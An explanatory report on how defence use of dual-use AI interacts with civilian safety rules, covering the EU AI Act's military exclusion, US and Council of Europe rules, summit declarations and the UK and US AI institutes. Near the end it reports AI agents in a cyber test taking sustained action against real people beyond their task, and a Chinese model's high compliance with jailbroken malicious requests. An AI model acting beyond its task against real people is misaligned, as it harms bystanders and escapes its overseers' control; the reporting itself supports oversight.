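# Defence uses of dual-use AI and their effect on civilian safety commitments

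## What dual-use AI is and how defence can affect civilian safety commitments

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that serves both civilian and military purposes. The term covers models, software, and the data and hardware behind them. It comes from export control. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's law portal, EU trade rules class any item with both civil and military uses as dual-use, including software and technology.

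Governments and companies have made various commitments to keep AI safe, most of which concern civilian life. Armed forces buy, adapt or download the same systems. Experts have tended to discuss civilian AI safety and military use separately. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that debate on AI and international security focused for years almost exclusively on military applications, although advances in civilian AI can also undermine peace. This separation leaves open the question of what happens to a civilian safety commitment when a defence ministry wants the technology it covers.

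### An example: finding a person from the air

Suppose a rescue team sends up a drone to look for a missing hiker. An image-recognition model marks the spots in each picture that resemble a person and gives each spot a score. The team chooses a threshold, and the model reports the spots that score above it. If the threshold is low, the model reports more of the people who are there, but also more rocks and bushes.

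Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured how well this works. They took YOLO11n, a standard detector that anyone can download, and trained it further on aerial pictures to detect only people. They also tested having the drone send the 16 most promising snippets of each picture to a larger model on the ground, which scores them again. On pictures from mountain search exercises, the second scoring raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%. In drone video shot from 117 metres, a walking person was among YOLO11n's 16 best candidates in up to 92% of frames, but a person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes almost never was.

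This procedure works the same way whatever the reason for the search. The detector would also label a soldier on a hillside as a "person". Its weakness with motionless figures in earth colours applies to both uses, since such a figure could be an exhausted walker or a hidden rifleman. An army would still have to add a way to tell soldiers from civilians, because the detector does not distinguish between them.

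Newer detectors search images for whatever the user types. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) compared four of them on pictures of people under forest cover, replacing the word "person" with alternatives such as "hiker" and "victim". Before any extra training, "hiker" cut one detector's accuracy score from about 57 to 22 out of 100, while the other three scores changed by less than two points. The study did not test "soldier", but an operator can change such a tool's purpose by changing a word, and cannot assume that it will work as well afterwards.

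Engineers in the field know that civilian and military uses overlap. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) presents a method that combines images from many points along a flight path to make people under trees easier to detect. It lists wildlife observation and military and police surveillance among the method's other uses. Nature Asia (2025) reports that Kalluri and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 research papers and 23,000 patents on computer vision and found that the main focus was detecting humans.

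### What civilian and military users share

Dual use involves more than turning a finished product into a weapon. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes algorithms, datasets, expertise, purchasing models and organisational routines that move back and forth between humanitarian, police, border and military settings. Longo wrote the report within STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders at the same time, so neither use depends on diverting technology from the other.

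Some layers of dual-use AI are far easier to control than others. Chips are physical goods, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further on military data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) reports that commercial laboratories already help armed forces do this with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. The surrounding software (the operator's map, the radio link, the code that ranks alerts) carries over to military use with little change, and the engineers can move across too.

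Khlaaf and colleagues are most concerned about the data layer. They argue that training data is what distinguishes one AI system from another, because neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s and run on familiar kinds of hardware. Personal data that companies collected to tailor advertisements can also help an army monitor people and compile target lists. They suggest that military systems and personal data may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial foundation models.

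A rule that works on one layer can miss the others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Khlaaf and colleagues object that small models built for one military task escape such a threshold. YOLO11n supports their objection. It has 2.6 million parameters, while large language models have billions, and its training takes far fewer operations than the threshold.

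### Military roles

Armed forces use AI in office and intelligence work, in decision-support systems and in autonomous weapons. The hiker detector could serve in any of these roles. An analyst might use it to sort months of stored drone video. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. In such a system, the detector might show an officer a suspected position. In an autonomous weapon, the detector's output would start an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines such weapons as systems that, once activated by a person, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

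The roles differ in how many human steps lie between the model's output and the use of force, so an army can move the same software from one role to another by removing a step. Israel's Lavender system has only a few such steps. According to Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets, then analysts check the names and intelligence officers make the final choice. Because people make that choice, Lavender is decision support, however quickly they work.

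Autonomy is also separate from AI. As the ICRC points out, many air-defence systems fire on their own by simple fixed rules and contain no AI in the usual sense. According to the ICRC (2026), armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision, but the limits on where they may use them and against which targets are loosening. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out decision support.

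### Civilian safety commitments and their force

A civilian safety commitment is a law, declaration, company policy or norm meant to limit harm from AI or digital technology in civilian life. A contract can also set such limits when a supplier writes its own rules into the terms of sale. These commitments differ in what happens when they are breached and in who can change them.

| Class | What can follow a breach | Who can change it |
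|---|---|---|
| Law | Fines, court orders, a ban on the product | The legislature |
| Contract | A claim for damages, or an end to supply | The parties together |
| Company policy | The company cuts off the user | The company alone |
| Non-binding norm | Criticism and loss of reputation | The states or bodies that endorsed it |

The legal force of a safety commitment does not determine whether it covers military use. A statute that exempts defence binds a hospital strictly but does not bind an army, while a clause in a supply contract may bind the army for as long as the contract lasts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use concerned terms that a private company had set.

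The restrictions on the forest pictures released with the detector study are among the weakest. The collection's terms discourage uses that could harm people, including lethal autonomous weapons, but its licence requires only attribution, non-commercial use and the same terms for anything derived from it. The four detectors have standard open-source licences, which do not limit what they are used for, so an army that ignored the stated terms on harm would break no rule about weapons.

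### The law that applies where civilian rules stop

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every means and method of warfare, even where a civilian AI statute excludes military uses. The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks at military objectives and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to reduce that harm, even when it would not be excessive. Detecting a person with an AI system does not establish whether that person is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, or whether commanders have taken feasible precautions.

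Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. Instead of rejecting the vehicle, the reviewer can attach conditions that commanders must follow.

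On Buchan's reading, a state must review a dual-use system as soon as it settles on a military application, even if it was studying the system for a civilian use such as police surveillance. Software that supplies information for targeting counts as a "means of warfare" even if a human makes the final decision, but software for navigation or mapping does not. A mountain rescue service could therefore use the hiker detector without a review, but a defence ministry would have to review it once it considered using it for targeting. The ministry could not rely on the seller's assurances, because the buying state has to make its own assessment.

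In practice, states fall well short of this. Buchan cites a 2019 count that found fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons at all. The United States has not joined the Protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program that just suggests targets may not be covered. Systems that keep learning after delivery are also difficult to review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, while Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change.

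### How defence weakens or strengthens a commitment

The most direct way to weaken a safety commitment is to exempt defence from it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) repeatedly found such exclusions in the AI frameworks it surveyed, with the European Union's AI Act as the clearest case. An exclusion leaves the rules for civilian users unchanged, but it allows a developer to sell the same model under two regimes.

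A defence ministry can put pressure on AI suppliers because it is a large customer. It can take its money elsewhere or ask for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the company. Suppliers' resistance may be modest. In the interviews with commercial AI firms behind *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), nobody called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker", though some distinguished dual-use technology from work with a uniquely military purpose. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a system designed to do harm, which it likens to a weapon, from a general-purpose tool such as a hammer. This distinction is reasonable for a company that wants to refuse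 to build bombs, but it does little to limit the military use of person detection, which always counts as a general-purpose tool.

Defence can also draw people and institutions away from civilian safety, as when a public testing body turns to military threats or engineers leave for defence work. Policymakers' attention is also limited, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that concern about hypothetical AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn it away from the surveillance and targeting systems that armies already use. Secrecy also hides failures from outside researchers and regulators who could have learned from them.

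Competition between states can also affect civilian safety commitments. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China serves to justify lower safety thresholds, first in military systems and then in civilian ones. A government might accept stricter limits if it could check that its rivals had done so too, but software is hard to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical on the outside, but no comparable measurement exists for an AI model.

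The influence can also run the other way. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later proposed that nuclear power should expose the public to no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. They add that military safety standards such as MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's procedure for finding and reducing hazards, can set precedents for civilian systems, and that civilian standards can do the same for military systems. A strict military standard would improve civilian practice, but they fear that a lax one is now coming into civilian use.

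Defence money and skills could fill gaps in testing. *AegisBench* (2026) notes that the two standard collections of search-and-rescue pictures were taken on calm, clear, well-lit days. When its tests simulated low light, all three detector designs found nobody. An army that operates at night has good reason to pay for improvements. It also has specialists in deception, who would look for tricks such as one Buchan mentions, altering a school bus so that a model mistakes it for a military transport. Fixes for either fault would also help civilian users if the army shared them.

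### Three questions for comparing commitments

Commitments as different as a statute and a voluntary norm become comparable when the same questions go to each:

1. Does the commitment cover defence on its own terms?
2. Did it change what a military did?
3. Did military demand change the commitment?

The text of a safety commitment usually shows whether it covers defence uses. To assess whether military demand has affected the commitment, one can compare earlier and later versions and look at what happened in between. However, a company that drops a rule soon after a defence contract may have done so for some other reason.

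It is much harder to establish whether a commitment changed military conduct. Buchan notes that governments often classify weapons reviews, which adds to doubts about whether states carry them out at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left defence out of its counts because an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

Full disclosure would not settle whether a commitment changed a military's decision, because it would not show what the military would have done without the commitment. Suppose an army tries the hiker detector for targeting and then drops it. It may have done so because of a company's usage policy, a legal adviser's objection, the budget, or the detector's failure to find most people who keep still. There is no otherwise identical army without the commitment to compare it with. Stronger evidence would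 be a document from the time that gives the commitment as the reason for a decision, or a case in which a military cancelled a programme it had already paid for and found to work.

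## Civilian AI laws and declarations that exclude military use

The EU AI Act, which regulates the sale and use of AI systems across the European Union, does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A European treaty on AI and human rights and the rules for AI in United States government agencies have similar exclusions, though all three differ in what they exclude. Most declarations from international AI summits do not mention defence.

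### What the EU AI Act excludes

The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish four levels of risk. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost no obligations.

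Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains the military exclusion. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to ministries and private contractors alike, whether or not the system has been modified. It also covers systems outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

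The words "in so far" limit the exclusion to particular uses, so the Act can cover a system's civilian use even when it doesn't cover an army's use of the same system. The word "exclusively" keeps products with both civilian and military purposes under the Act.

Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains how the EU AI Act treats systems used for both civilian and military purposes. A company that markets a system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply when armed forces use that system or a purely civilian one. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies, and that user must ensure the system complies.

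### How the exclusion entered the Act

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022, the national governments' joint position in the Council of the EU widened the exclusion by adding defence and national security and dropping "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 stayed close to the Commission's narrower wording. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* lists the Act's scope among the points that made a compromise difficult. The final text covers military, defence and national security purposes, but restores "exclusively". European Sources Online dates the informal agreement to 9 December 2023 and the signing to 13 June 2024. The opening sentence of recital 24 still lacks "exclusively", although the recital's later passage on mixed products agrees with the article.

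Governments therefore widened the exclusion before the Act became law. It is less clear whether their armed forces asked for this. Intelligence services and interior ministries had at least as much to gain from the words "national security", and a joint position does not record who within each government wanted that wording.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amends the AI Act. It changes other paragraphs of Article 2 but leaves the military exclusion as it was. It also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

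| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
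| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Older high-risk systems that are not meant for public authorities have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date.

### A worked example: from rescue service to army to police

If a European company turns the hiker detector into a finished product and sells it to a mountain rescue service, the company is the provider under the Act and the rescue service is the deployer. Their duties depend on the product's "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

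Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a detector that marks people in pictures during a search already under way is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers only the uses it lists, which fall into eight areas. A listed use stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The closest entry covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching crews, and the detector does neither. It is also not a biometric identification system, because it does not compare anyone with a database to establish who they are.

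The company and the rescue service then have only light duties, chiefly to support their staff's understanding of AI. If the company gave the detector away under a free and open-source licence, even those duties would no longer apply. But if it advertised the detector as a way to decide which emergency gets a crew first, the detector would become high-risk. From December 2027, the company would then have to manage the detector's risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight. The deadline would be August 2030 for a version already on the market by December 2027 and meant for public rescue services.

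Next, the company sells the detector to an army, which uses it to look for enemy positions. The army has no duties under the Act, although the law of armed conflict applies, and using the detector for targeting would call for a weapons review. The company keeps its civilian duties if it markets one version to both customers. If it trains a separate version on pictures of camouflaged soldiers and sells it only to armed forces, it has no duties under the Act for that version because it is exclusively military. The difference is small here because the civilian duties are light, but it would matter for a high-risk product.

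Finally, the army lends its version to the police. The Act applies to the police use during the loan, and recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance. This is awkward because they did not build the system and the army may have classified its documentation. If they only want to find people on a hillside, the Act requires little of them, because its high-risk list for policing covers uses such as polygraphs and assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend, but not plain person detection.

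If the police connect the detector to software that compares faces with a watch list, the draft guidelines treat the connected components as one system. The combination then becomes remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. Under Article 25, a user who gives a system a new high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties, which start to apply only in December 2027.

Live face matching is already banned in publicly accessible places, which can include a mountainside as well as a town square. The police may use it only for a few purposes, including finding missing persons, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first and request permission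 within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

The Act would still apply if soldiers operated the drone for the police, because its definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police. But if the operation were classified as national security, the Act would no longer apply.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also lets a party choose not to apply the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights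 law, and the party's own democratic institutions.

A general condition still applies to an intelligence agency that monitors phone calls with AI, but not to an army that selects targets with AI. The condition adds little because states already had the obligations it contains under other treaties.

The convention has also been slow to take effect. According to Council of Europe material, it needs five ratifications, three of which must come from the organisation's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state and does not count towards the three. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Albania's signature but still showed no date for the treaty's entry into force for the EU.

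### Federal and state rules in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, required agencies to test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and set similar requirements for "high-impact" AI. Both memoranda exclude AI that is part of a "national security system".

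A federal statute defines that term by what a system does. The definition covers systems for intelligence, for commanding military forces and for weapons, along with others critical to military or intelligence missions. It excludes routine business software such as payroll, logistics and personnel management. A Pentagon tool that screens job applications is therefore subject to the civilian rules, unless it handles classified information. The EU Act has no such list, and it is debatable whether a defence ministry's recruitment software serves a "defence purpose".

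In October 2024 the Biden administration wrote a separate framework for the excluded systems. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses it required risk assessments and testing, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive these. Three months later President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the framework and told officials to review everything done under that order. The administration could change or withdraw the framework without a vote in Congress.

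California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It has no general exemption for models sold to the military, so a developer must still publish a safety framework for a model that the Pentagon uses. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the framework need not address what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties for large developers. Neither state could go much further, because states have no power to regulate federal military operations.

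### What the summit declarations say about defence

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration from the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The declaration lists housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice as areas where AI is already in use. Its concerns about the most capable models centre on cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and it does not mention armed forces.

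At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for military customers, so read literally, they cover a model sold to a defence ministry. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can leave military uses out of them.

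The Paris summit of February 2025 gave safety less attention. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries supporting the final statement, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain objected partly because the statement did not address national security. Some governments signed a separate declaration in Paris on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The Delhi summit of February 2026 organised its work under seven themes, including human capital and science but not defence.

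The most recent text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking teeth.

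The Paris Call neither includes nor excludes military use, but several of its terms limit what it could achieve for military systems. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which may not include a copy on a military network. The signatories agree to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, and a government can easily regard anything about defence as sensitive. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In France, Finland and the Netherlands those standards include the AI Act, so the Act's military exclusion also limits this promise.

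### Arguments for and against the exclusion

The legal argument for the EU exclusion rests on the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that this does not justify such a broad exclusion. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes what a state does itself from what it requires of private firms. When a national security measure imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU rules apply and the court can review the measure. The Act's exclusion does not make this distinction, and the article concludes that the exclusion contravenes earlier case law. A future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

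The argument that the EU lacks the competence to legislate is even weaker for defence than for national security. The EU already has laws on defence procurement and exports of dual-use goods, and the AI Act also regulates products on a market. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that procurement rules do not affect how an army fights, whereas a legal duty to build human oversight into a weapon would. This is a good reason to exclude weapons and targeting software, but not translation or recruitment tools.

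The practical argument for excluding military use is secrecy. An enemy could learn from a public register or an incident report what a detector misses, such as people who keep still in earth-coloured clothes. The Act already handles a milder version of this problem in policing. Providers of high-risk police and border systems do not have to put the instructions for use in the EU's database, and police notices about live face recognition leave out sensitive operational data. Lawmakers could have written similar exceptions for armed forces instead of excluding military use. But even a confidential file at a civilian regulator gives a wartime enemy one more place to look for secrets, and few such regulators have staff who can judge a military system.

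Recital 24 also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities. Civilian product law has no concept of a lawful target, and a requirement to minimise risks to health makes little sense for a missile. Critics can still object that international humanitarian law has no counterpart to many of the Act's duties. It does not require an army to check its training data for bias or to keep logs, and few states are known to review their new weapons. Data protection law fills part of the gap. The Verfassungsblog version of Vogiatzoglou's article notes that this law generally applies to AI systems that process the personal data of people in the EU. Court rulings have limited its national security exclusion. A government can also write specific rules for military AI, as the United States did in its 2024 framework, but that framework's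 uncertain future shows that such rules have little protection.

Critics also fear that systems built under the exclusion will be put to civilian use. Human rights groups have warned that police might use the national security exemption to avoid the Act's bans, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* reports. Defenders can point to recital 24, which applies the Act to military systems when they are used for other purposes. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission also wants the exclusions read narrowly, and its guidelines place the EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, within the Act. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

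National security and public security overlap, most obviously in counter-terrorism, and the authority that wants to use a system is often the first to decide which one is at stake. A regulator also has to learn of a loan before it can act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, so there is no public example of how an authority would treat a police force that invoked national security.

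The exclusion covers only products that are exclusively for defence, so a company that also wants civilian customers cannot escape the Act by labelling its product as defence. This limits the last objection, that the exclusion rewards such labelling. It may even help armed forces, since a company that builds one version for both markets has to build it to the civilian standard. A company can still split its product in two, as in the worked example, and offer the less tested version to the army. It has little reason to do so before December 2027, when high-risk civilian systems start to cost more to bring to market.

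## Government AI safety institutes and their turn to national security

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, to test the most capable models and study their risks. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Companies submit their models voluntarily. Neither institute is a regulator or has authority over how armed forces use AI.

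### How testers work with security agencies

Developers often give the testers access to a model before its public release. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, they frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A normal version would refuse to help with an attack, so the testers could not see what it is capable of. With the modified version, they can set tasks such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a laboratory procedure, and compare the results with those of human experts or earlier models. A separate test of the normal version shows how easily a user can get around its safeguards, and the company can then make changes before release.

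Civilian scientists cannot do all AI safety testing alone. Judging whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous requires classified knowledge, and few AI researchers have clearance. Defence and intelligence agencies can supply experts and secure computers, but they can also use the results for their own purposes. For example, knowing which model is best at breaking into networks would help both a hospital's network defenders and a military hacking unit.

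### The British institute

The institute grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. Its founding plan listed four subjects for testing: dual-use capabilities such as hacking and biology, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In an early test of social effects, researchers found that a language model's career advice to teenagers varied with their parents' wealth. The institute's links with intelligence also date from the taskforce, whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

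The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

The AI Security Institute's later research largely supports Kyle's account. The institute is still part of the civilian science ministry, and it continues to test for cyber misuse. In one comparison, it found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute also continued to address loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million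 fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

The institute also continued some research on social effects. It published a study in *Science* in which almost 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuasion is easier to justify as a security subject than biased career advice, the kind of harm the institute stopped studying, because hostile governments run influence campaigns.

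The institute still published its own failures after it was renamed. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped. By 1 October the institute was able to resume most of its testing.

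Access to models is a bigger problem. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical experts despite paying less than industry, but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute's closer links with British defence had not given it any way to compel access.

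### The American institute before and after its renaming

The US institute made its first agreements with companies in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to major new models before and after release, for what NIST described as research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks. The institute also worked on how to label and detect AI-generated content.

The institute gained a formal link with defence three months later, while President Biden was still in office, when it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate tests across government. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA) among its members. Other members came from the energy and homeland security departments and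 the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and "conventional military capabilities" (MeriTalk). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

The Trump administration began to drop social harms from the institute's remit before renaming it. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness. They also omitted work on labelling AI-generated content and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

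In June 2025, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's role. The centre would be industry's main contact in government and would lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The statement did not name loss of control as one of these risks. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

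Carvao (2025) saw emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

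Assessments of Chinese models soon became a large part of the centre's published work. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The report also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, so the centre still tested for bias when it concerned a rival state's propaganda. The comparison was useful to businesses choosing a model, but it also promoted American products.

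Promoting those products had become an explicit aim. NIST's (2026) March slides list five focus areas for CAISI: wider adoption of AI in the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The first two are more industrial policy than defence. The centre also kept some civilian work, including statistical guidance for testers and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

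In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit models to CAISI before release. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and TRAINS experts take part. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models never released to the public.

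### The White House's undisclosed safety measures

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release. The order gave much of the work to other agencies. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

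The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Its director therefore has a reason unrelated to civilian users' safety to keep some findings secret. A company might want to know about a weakness its model can exploit, while the NSA might prefer to use that weakness. No public evidence shows that findings from a CAISI test have been kept secret for this reason.

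A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

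Republican senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible, because outside researchers built on them and businesses used them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued that outside influence and cuts to agencies undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

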